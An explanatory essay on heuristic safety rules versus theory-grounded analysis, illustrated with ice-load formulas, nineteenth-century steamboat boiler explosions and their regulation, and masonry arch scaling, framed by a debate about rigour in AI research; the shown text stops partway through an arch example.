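# Safety rules learned from experience, and when they need formal theory to be reliable

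## Rules from experience and analysis from theory

Safety engineers try to keep machines, structures and software from harming people. Some of their rules come from experience. People build something, it fails, somebody studies the failure, and the lesson becomes a rule for the next builder. Other rules come from analysis. An engineer writes down how something works, uses that to derive how it could fail, and sets limits that exclude the failure. Most working rules combine experience and analysis, and the mix matters most when somebody builds a thing larger, faster or stranger than anything on record. Builders of boilers and long bridges were once in that position, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about whether they are too.

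### A rule for crossing ice

A common safety rule in cold countries is to keep a load off a frozen lake until the ice is thick enough to carry it. The Canadian researcher L. W. Gold collected reports from the pulp and paper industry of vehicles and horses that had broken through, with their weights and the thickness of the ice. Gold summarised the reports in the formula P = Ah², where P is the load in pounds, h is the thickness in inches and A is a number derived from the reports. Gold (1971), in *Use of Ice Covers for Transportation*, found that good ice could carry up to 250h², or 25,000 pounds on ten inches of ice. However, some ice covers had failed at loads as low as 50h², or 5,000 pounds at the same thickness. Gold attributed the early failures to vehicle speed, stress from a drop in temperature, and fatigue and poor quality in the ice.

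Suppose a driver wants to park a truck overnight on an unfamiliar lake in a warm March, the truck is heavier than any in Gold's reports, and nobody has tried this before. The driver could draw some confidence from a long record of earlier crossings if they resembled this case, or from an explanation of why ice breaks if it covered parked vehicles and warm weather.

A *heuristic safety practice* is a rule that people follow because it has coincided with few accidents so far, without a derivation of why it works. It becomes a *best practice* when it is written down and a profession, company or law recommends or requires it. The Government of Alberta's *Working on ice* (2024) is an example, and its latest version changed the allowable loads for different ice thicknesses. Writing a rule down makes it easier to teach, enforce and correct, but adds no evidence that it is right.

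A *theory-grounded analysis* derives a safety conclusion from a stated model of how something works and fails, and lists its assumptions. Each way of failing is a *failure mode*. For example, a sheet of ice can crack under a moving truck or sag slowly under a parked one, and an analysis of the first may be useless for the second.

The *domain of validity* of a rule or theory is the range of sizes, materials, loads and settings within which it holds. *Extrapolation* means using it outside the cases in which it has been tested. An extrapolation may still fall inside the domain of validity, but the user often cannot tell. Even an extrapolation that looks harmless, such as applying a formula to lighter loads, can go wrong. For a 200-pound walker, P = 250h² gives a required ice thickness of about 0.9 inches. Lake Ice's *The Bearing Strength of Ice for Recreational Activities* warns that, for recreational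 weights, Gold's formula gives thicknesses at or below the point of breakthrough. Canadian guidance advises against using such a formula for loads under 5,000 kilograms.

A *track record* is a record of a system's use, measured in hours, miles or trials, and of its failures. *Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use, as when fishermen in April follow a rule that haulage crews learned in January. The *factor of safety* is the load something can bear divided by the load people expect it to bear. An operator who limits traffic to 50h² on ice that could carry 250h² has a factor of five. The same limit gives a factor of about one on the worst ice in Gold's reports. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an ice road, it might combine drilled measurements of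 thickness, a load limit, a speed limit and a plan for closing the road in spring.

### Koen and Vincenti on what engineers know

The engineer Billy Vaughn Koen rejected a sharp line between heuristics and theory. The encyclopedia entry *Engineering Method* gives his definition of a heuristic as anything that offers plausible help with a problem but is ultimately "unjustified, incapable of justification, and fallible". This definition covers equations and graphs as well as rules of thumb. According to *Systems Engineering Heuristics*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, Koen argued that engineers can never know everything about how their product will interact with an uncertain world, so heuristics are all they have to act on. On this view, the "state of the art" is the set of heuristics that a profession uses at a given time, including factors of safety.

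In *The Engineering Method and the Heuristic*, Koen traces the idea to 1965, when he was a student and read a short book on Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. That same term, a class in artificial intelligence covered heuristic programming, which means writing programs without a fixed procedure guaranteed to give the answer. Koen put the two together and concluded that arithmetic was a heuristic, and before long that everything was.

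That goes further than Gödel's theorem supports, because the theorem limits what a formal system can prove and gives no reason to doubt ordinary sums. A weaker version of Koen's point is correct and matters for safety. Whoever applies an equation to a real lake is judging that the equation fits the lake, and that judgement can't be derived from an equation. But if every tool is a heuristic, the word no longer distinguishes Gold's formula from a calculation of the stress in the ice, which can also be wrong but, unlike the formula, comes with a list of assumptions to check. The narrower definition above keeps that distinction.

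Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, sorted engineering knowledge into six categories in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities", meaning procedures and habits of judgement. Rules of thumb from experience fall under practical considerations. Theoretical tools vary widely in strength. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues describe a range from pure mathematics, through physical theories of one particular device, to theories with ad hoc assumptions and simplifications that engineers may know to be wrong but find useful.

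*What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt, 2008) describes a study by Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg of three fairly small structural engineering firms near San Francisco. More than 70 percent of the knowledge the researchers saw in use came from practice rather than from the profession's established stock. But that figure includes knowledge of how to schedule work and deal with clients, and Bailey and Gainsburg treated the established stock as a precondition for learning anything further on the job.

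Stacey and colleagues also find that Vincenti's scheme has no proper place for methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team assesses how a design could fail, how likely and how severe each failure would be, and how to detect it. Engineers may have learned from experience to follow the procedure, but the answers they write into it come from physics. The origin of a rule can therefore differ from what supports it now.

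### Three things that go by the name of theory

Arguments about whether safety needs theory often stall because people mean different things by "theory". In AI, the debate tends to shrink to slogans for or against it, as the essay *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* complains, partly because people lack shared terms. The word has at least three meanings, and the ice example shows the limits of each kind of theory.

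A *measured regularity* is a pattern in data, such as P = 250h². It can be extrapolated to more cases of the same kind, and somewhat beyond them if it has already held over a wide range. A famous example in AI is scaling laws, which relate a neural network's error at the end of training to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that these laws have held across so many orders of magnitude that developers can forecast the result of a training run before paying for it. But a regularity doesn't show where it will stop holding, just as nothing in Gold's formula shows that it works badly for the walker.

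A *model of the mechanism* describes the parts and forces that produce the pattern. Here the model is an elastic plate resting on water. A load bends the plate and stretches its underside, and the ice cracks when the stretching stress exceeds its strength. In equations of this type, including Westergaard's, which Gold compared with the field reports, the greatest stress is proportional to P/h², multiplied by a factor that changes only slowly. Setting that stress equal to the strength of the ice gives P = Ah², the same form Gold had found from reports of broken ice. The model also explains why A rises and falls with the strength of the ice. An engineer who knows that a lake's ice is half as strong can therefore halve the load without waiting for the ice to fail.

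The mechanism also depends on speed and water depth, which a rule based only on thickness and weight leaves out. A vehicle presses the ice into a shallow bowl, and as the bowl moves it makes waves in the water below. If the vehicle travels at the speed of those waves, the ice bends further and is much more likely to break. *Safety on Floating Ice Sheets*, from the US Army's cold-regions laboratory, advises drivers to stay below 15 miles an hour for this reason, and warns that the danger is greater in shallow water. A rough calculation shows how the advice could fail. Long waves in shallow water travel at about √(gd), where g is the acceleration of gravity and d is the depth. In water two metres deep, that is 4.4 metres a second, or about 10 miles an hour, so a driver could stay under the limit and still travel at the speed of the waves.

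The plate model assumes that ice is elastic, so it doesn't apply to parked loads, under which ice slowly creeps. A load moving at one kilometre an hour puts significant stress on a metre-thick cover for less than 200 seconds, and *Engineering properties of freshwater ice* cites observations that ice behaves elastically over that time. For a load that will stand for more than about two hours, the Army laboratory's rule of thumb is to double the load before calculating the thickness. *Designing Ice Bridges and Ice Platforms* (Gold, 1981) reported that engineers did not yet have a validated analytical method for ice platforms, which carry loads for long periods.

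A *proof from stated assumptions* is the third kind. Suppose that

- the greatest stress in the ice is never more than cP/h², for some known number c;
- the ice is at least h₀ thick everywhere on the route;
- the ice breaks only if the stress exceeds s.

Then no load up to sh₀²/c will break the ice, because the stress is at most cP/h² ≤ cP/h₀² ≤ s. A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. Here, it is that the ice must not break under any load up to that limit. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that the system meets its specification, given listed assumptions. This guarantee covers every load and thickness that fits the assumptions, including combinations far from anything in Gold's reports. It doesn't cover thinner ice near the shore, which violates the second assumption, or a truck moving at the same speed as the wave it creates, which violates the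 first.

### Testing a theory, and relying on a rule

Testing and theory can be used together on one problem, though they are sometimes treated as alternatives. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, gives an example from his own research, the wind-tunnel tests of 1946 to 1948 at the Ames Aeronautical Laboratory in California. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had used a new theory of supersonic wings to calculate the drag on triangular ones. The theory, which treated air as frictionless, predicted that drag would fall to a low minimum if designers moved the wing's ridge, its line of greatest thickness, well forward.

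Vincenti's group built two wings, one with its ridge 20 percent of the way back from the leading edge and the other with its ridge at 50 percent, and tested both at about one and a half times the speed of sound. Puckett's theory predicted less drag for the wing with the forward ridge, but that wing had more. The group suspected friction, which the theory had left out. To see where the flow was turbulent, they coated the wings with a film of mostly glycerin, which dries more slowly where the air flows smoothly. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with the ridge at midpoint but only a quarter of the other. Turbulent air causes more friction, and the pressure pattern that gave the forward ridge its low drag in Puckett's theory had also caused the turbulence.

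The theory was still useful after the tests, because designers would still need to calculate the drag from pressure and then find some way to add the friction. The tests showed where the theory stopped being valid, and the researchers knew where to look because it explicitly assumed frictionless air. A formula fitted to old wings could have failed just as badly without giving them that clue. In AI, by contrast, testing often has to substitute for understanding because, as Nguyen argues, existing theory can seldom predict how a system will fail.

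The ice example also shows why a true rule can be a poor guide. On Gold's evidence, good ice carries up to 250h². But a driver with a drill can measure thickness far more easily than fatigue from last week's traffic or stress from last night's cold, and so may not know whether the ice is good. A rule is *reliable* when it keeps working as conditions change and its user can tell when it will stop working. A reliable rule need not be exactly true. Canadian workplace guidance counts white ice or snow ice at half its thickness, so 400 millimetres of clear ice and 200 of snow ice count as 500. The half is surely approximate, but users can see the layers, and the guidance adds that if water lies between them, users should stop applying the rule and count only the top layer.

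Such signs can come from knowing the mechanism or from measurement. Gold thought that instruments for measuring strain in the ice might bring progress on platforms even before anyone had a good theory of them.

### A proposed order of events

If theory helps people see where a rule will fail, safety may have to wait for theory. A forum author who writes as "cli" has proposed a sequence of four stages. People first build a thing by trial and error, then write down safety best practices, all of which are heuristics learned from that process. Next they gain a theoretical understanding of what they are doing, and only then can they advance safety engineering. Around the same time, cli says, they also get much better at building the thing.

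The author, cli, offered this as an intuition and doubted parts of it. Bridges seemed to fit, since people built many bridges and saw many fall before anyone developed safety engineering for them, and the pioneers of that field often had a background in formal mathematics. But cli did not know whether the field had advanced by developing new theory or by applying existing theory, or how much safety theories had helped people build better bridges. Safety might also need different theories from performance. For example, rust doesn't affect what a new bridge can do, but engineers must understand it to keep the bridge safe.

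The rust example is half right, because safety there needs both the performance theory and an extra theory about decay. Calculating the load on a new girder doesn't predict how fast the girder will corrode, so safety requires knowledge that the original design didn't. But once an inspector has measured how much steel is left, the ordinary theory of stress gives the load the girder can still carry.

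The ice rule is harder to fit into the sequence because methods for calculating the strength of an ice cover already existed when Gold began collecting reports of breakthroughs. Most people who used ice roads found these methods impractical, and some of the methods assumed uniform ice without cracks, which is rare on real lakes. The practical rule came later and worked better for a while.

One small case cannot settle whether cli's proposal is right. Because the proposal includes the word "only", its sequence is wrong as a general law if accidents fell a long way while the theory was missing or mistaken, even if theory later reduced them further. Steam boilers, stone arches and long bridges are a harder test of the proposal, because their builders left a record of what they knew, what they built and what failed.

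## How accidents became safety rules: steam boilers

In 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and told the audience that their field had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemists got some things right, including metallurgy, glass-making and several medicines. But their theories were false, and Rahimi thought machine learning had a similar weakness, because its methods often worked but researchers couldn't explain why. Machine-learning systems were entering health care and public debate, and he wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

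Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. In his view, theorists don't take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance, and blaming engineers in the meantime was like blaming James Watt for not being Carnot, the French physicist who later analysed the steam engine. LeCun added that a preference for provable methods had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked.

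Rahimi then explained that the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun doubted that neural networks would have simple theorems of their own, and he has kept to that general view. LeCun and Manyika (2026) say in *Learning Abstractions* that a model can make useful predictions without explaining anything.

LeCun's examples are about getting a machine to work. An owner notices on the first day if an engine can't pump water, but a boiler that is too weak may run for years before it bursts. So the history of steam engines could support LeCun on function but contradict him on safety. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, drew lessons for programmers from that history in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She argued that safe high-pressure engines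 required a deeper scientific foundation than low-pressure ones. The records of explosions partly support her argument.

### High-pressure steam and the wrong explanations

Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because the boilers might explode. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. Steamboats were the first to use them widely, and boiler explosions killed passengers and crew by scalding them, hitting them with iron fragments or throwing them into the river.

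Engineers added a safety valve, which released steam above a set pressure, and a lead plug, which was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions still kept increasing. Leveson says this was because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler and had assumed that operators would be careful. But many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that some engineers on the western rivers had served apprenticeships of only three months.

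Even the belief that high pressure was the main danger was doubtful. Langlois and colleagues cite an 1832 congressional report in which low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, had injured more people than high-pressure ones. This is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show that low pressure was more dangerous, only that low pressure didn't guarantee safety.

The explosions were so violent that many people thought ordinary steam pressure could not have caused them. One theory was that steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. Another was that when the water ran low, the steam above it became much hotter than normal, so that fresh water thrown into it flashed into vapour and burst the boiler.

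The great majority of steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. As the water level fell, it left metal exposed to the fire, and the hot metal weakened. This could explain the explosions, but believers in the flashing theory could point to those that happened just after an engine had restarted. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but observation alone didn't show why.

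### Blowing up boilers in a quarry

In 1830 the boiler of the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis. US Deadly Events' *1830 — Feb 24, steamboat Helen McGregor boiler explosion* collects estimates of about 30 to 60 deaths. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, an applied science society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache led the experiments from 1831 to 1836, and his team blew up test boilers in a quarry outside the city.

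According to the historian John Burke, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, the experimenters found that water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler. Injecting water into hot, unsaturated steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more water lowered it further. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.

The last result helps to explain why safety valves had disappointed people. A valve opens only when the pressure is too high. If corrosion or overheating has weakened the plate until it can no longer hold the normal working pressure, the boiler bursts while a properly working valve stays shut. Preventing this kind of failure requires other measures, such as inspection or a reliable supply of water.

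The experiments ruled out false explanations and left the plain one, that boilers burst when the pressure exceeded the strength of the metal. They did this without producing a general theory of steam. The findings spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and confusion about the causes continued into the debates of the 1840s. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the study. As late as 1866, a jury in Leicester, England, blamed an explosion on decomposed steam. Edward Marten, an engineer who collected records of such accidents, attributed it to a manhole that had weakened the boiler's shell.

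### The variable that plate thickness leaves out

Once strength was the issue, engineers could calculate part of the answer. Take a cylindrical boiler of radius r, wall thickness t and length L, holding steam at a pressure p above that of the air outside. Imagine cutting it in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the cut, which is p × 2rL. Two strips of wall hold them together, each of area tL. If the stress in the metal is σ, the strips pull back with a force of 2σtL. Setting the two forces equal gives

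σ = pr/t

The same reasoning for a cut across the cylinder gives a stress of pr/2t. The stress that tends to split a boiler along its length is therefore twice the stress that tends to blow off its ends. W. R. Johnson of the Franklin Institute reasoned this way, comparing the force of the steam with the combined strength of imaginary bars of metal.

Suppose a town's boilers all have a radius of 600 millimetres and plates 8 millimetres thick, and have run safely for years at 0.7 megapascals (MPa), or about 100 psi. The stress in the plate is 0.7 × 600/8 = 52.5 MPa. The town adopts a rule that 8-millimetre plate is safe at 0.7 MPa. Then somebody builds a boiler with a radius of 1,200 millimetres. It complies with the rule, but the stress in its plate is 105 MPa, twice the stress in the earlier boilers. The rule left out the radius, and nobody could have learned from the town's record that it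 mattered, because all the earlier boilers had the same radius.

The formula also has limits. It assumes the wall is thin, sound and evenly stressed, so it leaves out corrosion and the extra stress around rivet holes. It also doesn't cover a flat bottom, which bends, or an internal flue, which is under pressure from outside and can collapse. But engineers can check those assumptions, as they can with the plate model of ice.

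### The laws of 1838 and 1852

American states passed steamboat safety laws before Congress did. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they applied only to travel within each state. Congress did not act until after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people.

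That July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Inspectors had to examine boilers every six months and certify whether they were "sound and fit for use", but the act set no test for this. The owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit. The act also made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, though few victims sued. According to Langlois and colleagues, inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a thorough inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

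In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more exact law. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to a test pressure, which for high-pressure boilers was one and a half times the working pressure. The act also defined a standard boiler, 42 inches in diameter with plates a quarter of an inch thick, and allowed it 110 psi when new. Inspectors had to rate boilers of other diameters by their strength compared with this standard.

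The standard boiler has a radius of 21 inches, so the stress in its plate is 110 × 21/0.25 = 9,240 psi, or about 64 MPa. In the example above, the stress in the narrower boiler is below that level, and the stress in the wider one is far above it. To limit the wider boiler to the same stress, an inspector would cut its pressure from 0.7 to about 0.42 MPa. The act doesn't print the formula, but it specifies the diameter, which the town's rule left out.

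The 1838 act had required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which kept the pressure down but didn't replace any water. The 1852 act required an ample supply of water to the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", and a water level at least four inches above the flue. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and they now licensed engineers and pilots.

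The law was unpopular with some of the people it governed. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition whose real aim was repeal. The Evans safety guard, a device introduced by the Treasury, also met resistance. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats it as a failure of "scientific technology", a device that had scientific backing but worked badly on the river.

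### Did the laws work?

The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Leveson repeats these figures. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths in the same period at about 3,270. Newspapers and officials missed some accidents and disagreed about others, so both totals are estimates.

Totals also don't show whether boilers became safer, because river traffic was growing fast. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated explosions and deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. The averages below come from their yearly rates.

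| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 5.4 | 39 |
| 1831–1838 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1839–1851 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

Explosions per mile had fallen to about a sixth of their early level before the 1852 act. People at the time could easily have missed this because the number of explosions rose. The yearly figures imply four explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, while travel grew more than thirtyfold.

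The explosion rate in the table halved after the 1838 act, but it was already falling. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, they found no statistically significant effect from the 1838 act. They did find one from the 1852 act, and their main estimate implies that it cut the explosion rate by about 65 percent relative to the trend. The effect disappeared when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the start date instead.

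That is fairly good evidence for the second law, but it covers only eight years, and other things had changed at about the same time. In the years just before the act, more boats adopted glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler heads and a separately driven pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was docked. Hunter credited much of the earlier progress to anonymous foremen and mechanics who machined shafts more precisely or made boilers easier to clean.

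Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding research and spreading the results than by regulating. Their statistics can't test this because they don't measure who read the research. The two effects are also not entirely separate, because research could show that looking at a boiler was a poor test, but an owner in a hurry had little reason to pay for a better one until the law required it.

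### Inspection, insurance and the ASME code

The British Parliament had looked into boilers much earlier, after a cast-iron boiler exploded in London in 1815 because one side was too thin. In 1817 a committee recommended wrought iron, inspection, pressure tests and two safety valves, each set to a third of the test pressure. Parliament did not act on the advice, and private companies later took up inspection.

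Marten was chief engineer of one such company, which inspected and insured boilers. His 1872 book, *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, reprinted a paper in which he had listed 1,046 explosions since 1800, with 4,076 deaths. He attributed 145 explosions to wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates and rivets, 137 to excess pressure, often because someone had wedged or overloaded a valve, and 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs. Collapsed internal tubes caused 119. Another 114 came from low water, deposits that kept water off the plates, or bad positioning over the fire, and nine came from outside causes such as lightning. The remaining 397 were too uncertain to classify, and Marten thought many of the other attributions were wrong.

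He advised investigators to find the first tear. Any damage after it is an effect of the explosion, but people who arrived at a wrecked boiler often mistook that damage for the cause. He also wanted engineers to keep a shared library of reports with sketches, and use it as lawyers use precedents.

In the United States, the 1852 act covered passenger steamboats but not locomotives or factory boilers, and it didn't prevent the worst accident on the rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana* stopped at Vicksburg, where workers cut out a bulging section of boiler plate and riveted a thinner piece in its place. The boat then took on more than 2,000 people, mostly freed prisoners of war, although its legal capacity was 376 passengers and a crew of 85. Three days later the boiler exploded, probably killing more than 1,500 people. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that the official inquiry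 blamed the repair, low water in the boilers, and the sloshing of that water as the boat rolled.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. It insured a boiler only after inspecting it, and kept inspecting it while the policy ran. By the start of 1888, according to the trade handbook *Steam*, the company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects. Unlike the inspectors of 1838, the company stood to lose money if it overlooked a defect, because it had to pay when an insured boiler burst.

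Inspectors could still miss defects. In March 1905 an old boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the roof, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. Inspectors had examined the boiler the previous December, and investigators blamed a "hidden defect". After another shoe factory explosion in 1906, Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler rules in the country. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a general code, and issued the code in 1914. It defined the maximum allowable working pressure, set minimum distances between rows of rivets and specified how much steam a relief valve must be able to release. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

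Leveson reports that in 1905, the year of the Brockton explosion, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. She attributes the gap to Britain's earlier enforcement of high standards. The United States had roughly twice as many people, so its death rate was still more than ten times Britain's. However, Leveson cites no separate source for the two death counts and doesn't say how many boilers each country had. The figures support the claim that Britain was safer, but they don't give an exact estimate of what enforcement achieved.

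### Was thermodynamics needed?

Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and physicists put the laws of thermodynamics into roughly their modern form around 1850. By then most of the fall in explosions per mile on the western rivers had already happened. The thin-cylinder formula requires only a balance of forces, and an inspector can test a boiler by pumping cold water into it without knowing anything about heat.

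The science of heat does explain why the explosions were so violent. At 0.7 MPa above atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 170°C. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and the water can't stay liquid above 100°C. Each kilogram releases about 300 kilojoules as it cools by 70 degrees, and boiling a kilogram takes about 2,260 kilojoules, so roughly 13 percent of the water turns to steam. Little more than a litre of water produces about 220 litres of steam almost at once, which is enough to explain the violence without hydrogen. But even this calculation needs only latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils, which the chemist Joseph Black had discovered and discussed with Watt before high-pressure engines existed.

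Boiler explosions are now rare, which Thomson credits to better control of boilers in operation, better steel, better ways of finding cracks, reliable welding and an understanding of how metal fractures. Thomson doesn't list thermodynamics, though engineers used it to make steam plants more efficient.

LeCun was therefore right that people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and they also made boilers much safer without it. This is evidence against a strict reading of cli's four-stage sequence, in which safety engineering has to wait for theory. But boiler safety did need a different theory, the strength of materials. The simplest part of that theory was available from the start, while the later parts, on cracks and fatigue, came after many of the deaths they could have prevented. Rahimi's request for simple experiments and simple theorems is a good description of what helped,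 since the quarry tests were simple experiments and σ = pr/t is close to a simple theorem.

### When trial and error teaches

An accident improves the next design only if someone survives to build it, notices the failure in time, and works out why it happened.

**Engineers can learn from accidents only if their field survives them.** The *Sultana* explosion killed more than 1,500 people, but other engineers and inspectors could still learn from it and apply the lessons to other boats. Good testing further reduces the harm from errors. Cold water under pressure stores very little energy, so a boiler that fails an inspector's test usually leaks or tears, where a boiler full of steam would have exploded. Leveson warned in 1994 that for some computer-controlled systems even a few accidents might be disastrous. If so, accidents are a poor way to learn how to make those systems safe.

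**People must notice errors soon.** Suppose builders install 500 boilers a year with the same flaw. If the flaw shows up after one year, 500 boilers need repair, and if it takes ten years, 5,000 do. The corrosion that leads to an explosion is slow and out of sight, but annual inspection helps people find it sooner. Somebody also has to report the errors. Marten thought that no type of boiler had exploded more often than the round "haystack" boilers at English collieries, yet most of these explosions went unrecorded because they happened in isolated places and did too little damage to attract attention.

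**People must trace errors to the right cause.** This was the hardest condition to meet with boilers. Explosions were frequent and public, yet people drew the wrong lessons from them for decades. More accidents at docks would not have settled whether the cause was flashing steam or weakened plate, because both theories predicted accidents there. The Franklin Institute settled the question with experiments that changed one factor at a time, since several factors almost always change together in an accident.

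The same problem arises when boilers don't fail. The owners in the imaginary town had no accidents, and they credited their safety to the thickness of the plate. They would have kept finding support for this belief as long as everyone built boilers of the same width.

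## Carrying a rule to a new size or form: stone arches and long bridges

The boiler rule in the imaginary town failed because it fixed the plate thickness at 8 millimetres. If the town had required a thickness of at least one seventy-fifth of the boiler's radius, the rule would have worked at any width, since the stress pr/t depends only on the ratio of r to t. Medieval church builders also set one dimension as a fraction of another, and used such rules for buildings of very different sizes. Galileo later argued that these rules must fail for large structures. Many historians believed him, although large churches built by these rules were still standing.

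### Proportional rules and the square-cube law

*Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes a late Gothic manuscript that derives the parts of a church from the span of its choir. If the choir spans 10 metres, the wall is 1 metre thick and the buttresses, which brace the wall against the vault's outward push, are 3 metres deep. Other Gothic rules set the depth of buttresses at about a quarter of the span, and Renaissance rules set it between a third and a half. Masons could apply the same rule to a chapel or a cathedral.

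Jacques Heyman, a Cambridge engineer who worked out a modern theory of masonry, writes in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* that builders found the right shapes by trial and error and then turned them into numerical rules. He traces such rules back to the Book of Ezekiel, which preserves part of a builder's manual from about 600 BC. These rules were heuristic safety practices by the definition used here, because nobody had derived them from an account of how a vault fails.

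Galileo published his objection in 1638. Suppose a builder doubles every dimension of a beam that carries only its own weight. The volume, and so the weight, goes up eight times, while the area of the cross-section goes up four times. Each square centimetre of material therefore carries twice as much. In general, if every length grows by a factor k, then

stress ∝ weight/area ∝ k³/k² = k

This is the *square-cube law*. It implies that a structure of a given shape and material has a maximum size, and that building a larger one requires thicker parts or stronger material. Galileo illustrated it with a bone, which must become disproportionately thick to support an animal three times as long. He also applied it to ships, palaces and temples.

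The dome of St Peter's in Rome spans 42 metres and has much the same proportions as the dome of San Biagio in Montepulciano, which spans 14. By Galileo's argument, the stress in St Peter's should be about three times as high, but it has stood for centuries. If the law determines whether a church stands, the proportional rules are wrong and become more dangerous as churches get larger. Historians of engineering often accepted that the rules were wrong. Huerta quotes one who wrote in 1939 that Renaissance builders were caught in a "vicious circle of ignorance" because they couldn't calculate stress.

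The surviving buildings don't prove that the rules were good, because a historian can't measure the churches that fell down and disappeared. To show that the rules work at any size, and not just in the buildings that survived, we need an explanation of how an arch fails.

### Why an arch stands up

Half an arch falls over on its own, but in a complete arch the two halves lean on each other and push horizontally at the top. Each stone below the top adds its weight to this push, so the force points more steeply downwards as it nears the ground. The path of the force through the stones is called the *line of thrust*. In 1675 Robert Hooke pointed out that this line has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, with the stones pushing on each other instead of pulling as the links do.

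Stones without strong mortar can press against each other but hardly resist being pulled apart, so the line of thrust must stay inside the masonry. If it reaches the edge of the arch at some joint, the stones pivot about that edge and the joint opens on the other side, forming what engineers call a hinge. Three hinges do no harm, and an arch often develops them when its builders remove the wooden support and the banks give way slightly. A fourth hinge can turn the arch into a linkage that folds up.

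Heyman's theory assumes that the stone never crushes, the joints can't resist any pull, and the stones don't slide over one another. Under these assumptions, the *safe theorem* states that an arch cannot collapse under given loads if the designer can find one line of thrust that balances those loads and stays inside the masonry. This doesn't have to be the actual line of thrust, which is impossible to know because it moves whenever a foundation settles or a little mortar decays. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee in the sense defined earlier.

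The theorem also explains why the proportional rules work at different sizes. If a builder doubles every dimension of an arch, each stone weighs eight times as much, and every force is eight times as large. The directions of the forces stay the same, so the line of thrust keeps its shape and relative position, and if it fits inside the small arch, it also fits inside the large one. The stress doubles, as Galileo said, but an ordinary arch falls by folding up, which depends on its shape.

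Scaling can still go wrong when a load doesn't scale with the structure. A loaded cart weighs the same on every bridge, but a bridge copied at a tenth of the size weighs a thousandth as much, so the cart shifts its line of thrust much further. A proportional rule can therefore be riskier on a small bridge than on a large one, much as Gold's ice formula works worse for a walker than for a truck.

### An arch of 18 metres

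Huerta compares two ways to design a semicircular stone arch with a span of 18 metres. He uses the term *limit arch* for an arch just thick enough to contain one line of thrust. For a semicircle, that thickness is about 1/18 of the span, or 1 metre here. Any thinner arch collapses under its own weight.

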